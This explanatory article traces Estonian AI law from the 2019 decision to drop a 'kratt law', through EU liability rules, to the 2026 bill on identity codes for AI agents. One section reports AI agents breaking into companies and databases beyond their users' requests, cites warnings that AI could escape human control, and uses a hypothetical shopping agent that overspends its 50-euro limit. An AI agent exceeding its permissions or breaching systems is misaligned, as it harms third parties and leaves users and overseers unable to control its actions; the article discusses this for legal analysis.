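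Companies did not get the new grants straight away either. Officials had until November 2020 to prepare them, and in the meantime companies could apply under existing schemes, which were not reserved for AI, while the money lasted. The development voucher paid at most 20,000 euros per application, compared with the 50,000 proposed for a pilot, and half of its 6 million euro budget remained when the taskforce wrote its report. The product development grant paid up to 200,000 euros, but only to manufacturers, and its total budget was 1 million. Chief data officers had to wait for a budget request in February 2020. For #bürokratt, the ministry had to finish a concept by December 2019 and a pilot by September 2020.

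The government also promised to update the e-Estonia Council on progress once a year. The OECD's *National AI Strategy 1.0* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, lists this arrangement but records no evaluation of the plan. Riigikontroll found in May 2025 that the ministry had never compiled a report on how it carried out any of its AI plans.

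## Why was the kratt law dropped, and what came after it?

Estonia's AI Taskforce advised against a kratt law in May 2019 because its lawyers concluded that existing law, with some amendments, could attribute a kratt's acts to the people behind it. They also rejected legal status for AI systems and a central register. In 2026, however, the government proposed a register, which would not give AI any rights.

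### The reasoning of May 2019

The lawyers' main premise was that kratts are human tools and will remain so for the foreseeable future. A kratt's actions express, directly or indirectly, the intention of the people who set its tasks, even if they have left it a lot of freedom. The lawyers knew of no "super agents" that could operate independently and had intentions of their own, so the law only had to address humans.

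They thought that giving an AI system legal status would create "illusionary legal certainty" and leave liability unresolved. They also thought that a central register of systems without that status would regulate a problem before it existed, and that developers could deal with the problem themselves through open standards and shared information.

The lawyers still wanted changes to the law. They asked the state to remove outdated rules that stood in the way of kratts and to make clear who is liable and to what extent. They also wanted limits on AI wherever it would probably cause significant harm without state intervention.

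### Do these arguments hold for the agents of 2026?

By 2026 many people were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. Some agents had done things their users presumably never asked for. Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026) mentions reports of AI systems breaking into companies and of a breach of Australian government databases. Juhan Lepassaar, head of the EU's cybersecurity agency, denied that agents act independently. He said an agent runs a language model repeatedly, planning and adjusting until it reaches a goal that people have set, and exploits loopholes in instructions that are too flexible. A week earlier, researchers and company executives had warned at the United Nations that AI could escape human control.

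Lepassaar's account supports the 2019 lawyers on an agent's goals but less so on its methods. A user might ask an agent to collect data about a company, and the agent might break into a database to get it. The goal came from the user, but nobody intended the break-in. It is an indirect expression of the user's intention only if "intention" means little more than that the user started the program.

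This matters less for compensation, because Parliament could make users liable for their agents as keepers are for their animals, even if agents one day had intentions of their own. Criminal law is harder to apply because it generally requires a guilty state of mind. A user who did not want the break-in and could not have foreseen it has probably committed no crime, and the agent cannot commit one.

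The argument against legal status is strong for damage claims. An agent that owns nothing cannot pay, so a claim against it is worthless. Parliament could require a fund or insurance for each agent, but people would have to pay for either, and compulsory insurance for users would provide the same protection without a new legal status. However, the 2017 lawyers had proposed the robot-agent mainly to make contracts reliable, which the taskforce's objection about liability does not address.

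The objection to a register was about timing, and it was reasonable in 2019, when the state's own AI systems made no decisions independently. By 2026, people were giving AI agents their credit card details to buy flights, and online services had no standard way to tell whether a person or a program was placing the order.

### What the lawyers proposed instead

Between private parties, the lawyers wanted a kratt's acts to count as the acts of its user, whether a person or a company. Under this rule, the 80-euro order that Mari's shopping agent placed despite her 50-euro limit would count as hers, and she would owe the shop the full price. The shop would be safer than under the robot-agent model, but Mari's limit would no longer protect her unless contract law gave her some other defence.

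If a public authority used a kratt for its official tasks, the kratt's acts would count as the authority's own under the State Liability Act. The authority could not avoid liability by blaming the kratt's creator or errors in the data. If it had not done enough, before and during use, to make sure the kratt worked properly, the law would treat any damage the kratt did as wrongfully caused by the authority. A person refused a benefit because of a faulty system could therefore claim against the authority without first identifying the supplier at fault.

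Estonia's AI Taskforce adopted no firm rule on strict liability, only the broad principle that those who benefit from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, even if its behaviour is unpredictable. A user who had to pay could then share the cost with the developer or manufacturer. The lawyers did not consider software dangerous in itself, so they left judges to decide case by case whether a particular use was a source of greater danger. For medical applications and service robots, which can injure or kill people, they suggested analogies with the existing liability rules for animals, road surfaces and pharmacies.

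This approach avoids burdening harmless chatbots with rules meant for cars. But it leaves liability unclear until somebody sues and a court decides, even though the lawyers wanted clear rules. They did recommend further analysis of kratts that directly affect life and health.

They also wanted wider rules on *instrumental execution*, which means committing a crime through someone or something else. If a company used a kratt for its own benefit and an offence resulted, both the company and the manager or representative with the most immediate control over the kratt could be held responsible. Another proposal was to punish the creation of a kratt that threatens property or the environment. This offence would need a narrow definition, since almost any heavy machine poses some threat to property.

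The lawyers also recommended reviewing the consumer's burden of proof, which complex software could make impossible to meet. They left most of the details to the EU, where an expert group formed in 2018 was already advising the European Commission on product liability. EU law allowed member states to abolish the manufacturer's defence that nobody could have detected the defect at the time. Five countries had done so, two of them for all sectors, but Estonia had kept the defence.

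The lawyers proposed abolishing needless requirements for human involvement in public administration, such as a signature on a document that a machine could issue. The law had already allowed automation in the fast-track procedure for payment orders since 2014. The lawyers did not rule out similar automation elsewhere in legal proceedings but wanted a deeper analysis first.

Pilving and Mikiver argued in 2020 that complex administrative decisions must stay with humans. Where the law gives an official a choice, the official has to weigh the circumstances of the case and give reasons for the decision. A system trained on earlier cases can predict what officials usually decide, but a prediction is not a legal reason, and it may be wrong for an applicant whose situation is unusual. A speeding fine based on a camera image involves much less judgement, so it is easier to automate.

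### From a promised bill to the EU's AI Act

The government missed both of its target dates for a bill, March 2019 and June 2019. In June the e-Estonia Council approved the AI action plan instead and said that no separate act was needed.

Within about a year, reports appeared that Estonia again intended to draft a "kratt law". They were based on the Ministry of Justice's 2020 paper on regulating the effects of algorithmic systems. Estonian ministries write such papers before drafting a bill, to describe the problem and ask others whether a new law is the right answer. The ministry was now concerned with how automated systems affect people, rather than with the legal status of robots. The name "kratt law" probably returned because it was short and familiar, and by then people could apply it to any general Estonian law on AI.

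In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and the main work on general AI rules moved to the EU. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state and takes precedence over national law, so Estonia would have risked passing an act it soon had to change. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on those who develop or use high-risk systems. It does not give algorithms legal status or decide who compensates people harmed by AI.

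### Who is liable at the end of 2026?

Estonia has no special law on liability for AI. Private claims fall under the general rules of the Law of Obligations Act on fault, strict liability and defective products, and claims against public authorities fall under the State Liability Act.

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while older products stay under the previous rules. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles the dispute over whether intangible software counts as one. It also extends compensation to the loss of private data.

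The new directive addresses much of the problem of proof that the lawyers raised in 2019. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, provided the victim shows that this is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. In 2022 the Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have helped victims with claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Product liability still does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a trading program's bad deals.

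### Identity codes for AI agents

The state returned to the subject of AI agents on 17 June 2026, when Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal from his AI advisory board, Eesti.ai, to develop "AI ID codes", according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An agent could then act for a person, company or organisation within clear limits, and others could verify and audit what it did. The user could limit it to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a certain sum. Without such limits, people may have to give an assistant access to all their rights, services and data.

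Foreign coverage repeated the misunderstanding of 2017. Michal himself had called the code "an AI personal identification code" in a post quoted in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), and Bloomberg ran a headline saying that Estonia would grant bots legal rights. Luukas Ilves, a former government chief information officer, objected that the plan included no new rights or legal personhood. In the personal essay *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) explained the idea using the personal code that every Estonian resident has. Databases use that code to identify the person a record or permission concerns. It is not secret and does not give access to anything.

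An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in under her own identity, and the tax authority's system can check what the company has allowed her to do. If an agent does the same work with its user's login, the system can't distinguish it from the user. Ilves described a design in which a person would receive a second code from a visibly different series, probably beginning with 9. The state would keep the code in a separate register and link it to the owner. It would identify the owner's machines as a group, so someone who ran dozens of agents would need only one code.

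The bill that followed was narrower, and officials prepared it in a hurry. Other bodies had 12 days to comment, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article on economy minister Liina Vahtras's wish to speed up the law. Vahtras had earlier run the e-Residency programme. The first plan let people and companies register several agents each. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the revised version let only individuals register, with one agent each, until the government had seen how the system worked.

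The IT company Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory, and possibly dangerous if adopted unchanged. Arne Ansper, its development manager, pointed out that registration alone does not make an agent secure, because the agent also needs a way to prove its identity and sign, with security comparable to an ID card's. Without that protection, he warned, a user who gives an agent broad powers also gives attackers an easier way in. By the deadline, no ministry had approved the draft, and the Government Office was the only government body that had.

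The cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on 12 November. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the bill is meant to distinguish a person's actions from those of an AI agent acting in their name, and to make the agent's actions safe, controllable and traceable to a particular person. Supporters called it a bold step, while critics called it a PR stunt. The bill amends the Public Information Act, as Teige (2026) notes in *Estonia's Code for AI*. That act covers public information and state databases, while the rules on contracts and damages are in other laws.

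The government's June statement does not mention the kratt law, and neither do Vahtras's reported remarks. Officials do not appear to have drawn the comparison themselves, but the three approaches deal with many of the same questions:

| | Robot-agent (2017) | Taskforce's advice (2019) | Agent code (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State register | Yes, of robots and the limits on their authority | No | Yes, of codes linked to people |
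| Legal status for the software | Limited legal capacity without personhood | None | None |
| Limits on its powers | A list of transactions, the keeper's consent or a sum of money | No special system | Planned by type of action or by sum |
| Whose act is it? | The keeper's, if within the limits | The user's or the public authority's | The code shows whom the agent acts for, but the effect of exceeding a limit is unsettled |
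| Who pays for damage? | The keeper, producer or insurer | The user or authority, with strict liability case by case | No new rule announced |

The agent code most resembles the 2017 register in its practical purpose, since both let outsiders check whose machine they are dealing with. But the 2017 lawyers also wanted a shop to see, at the moment of sale, how much the agent could spend. If the new register shows only whose agent it is, a shop still cannot tell whether an order exceeds the agent's authority.

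The government has kept its 2019 position on legal status. Vahtras said the codes would not give agents identities of their own, according to Daily Baltic. The change from 2019 is the register itself, which the taskforce had thought developers could replace with open standards.

Michal said in June that it must be clear "who is ultimately responsible", but the government's statement did not settle who that would be. The Estonian Information System Authority is working on part of the answer in a separate project, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, which has a budget of 1 million euros and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. Its staff are working out how a public service can check an agent's authority, trace its actions to a responsible person or organisation, and stop it once the user withdraws permission. They treat access to information, the power to act and the power to sign as separate permissions,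 so an agent that may read a person's tax data could not automatically file a return, and one that may prepare an application might still need the user's signature.
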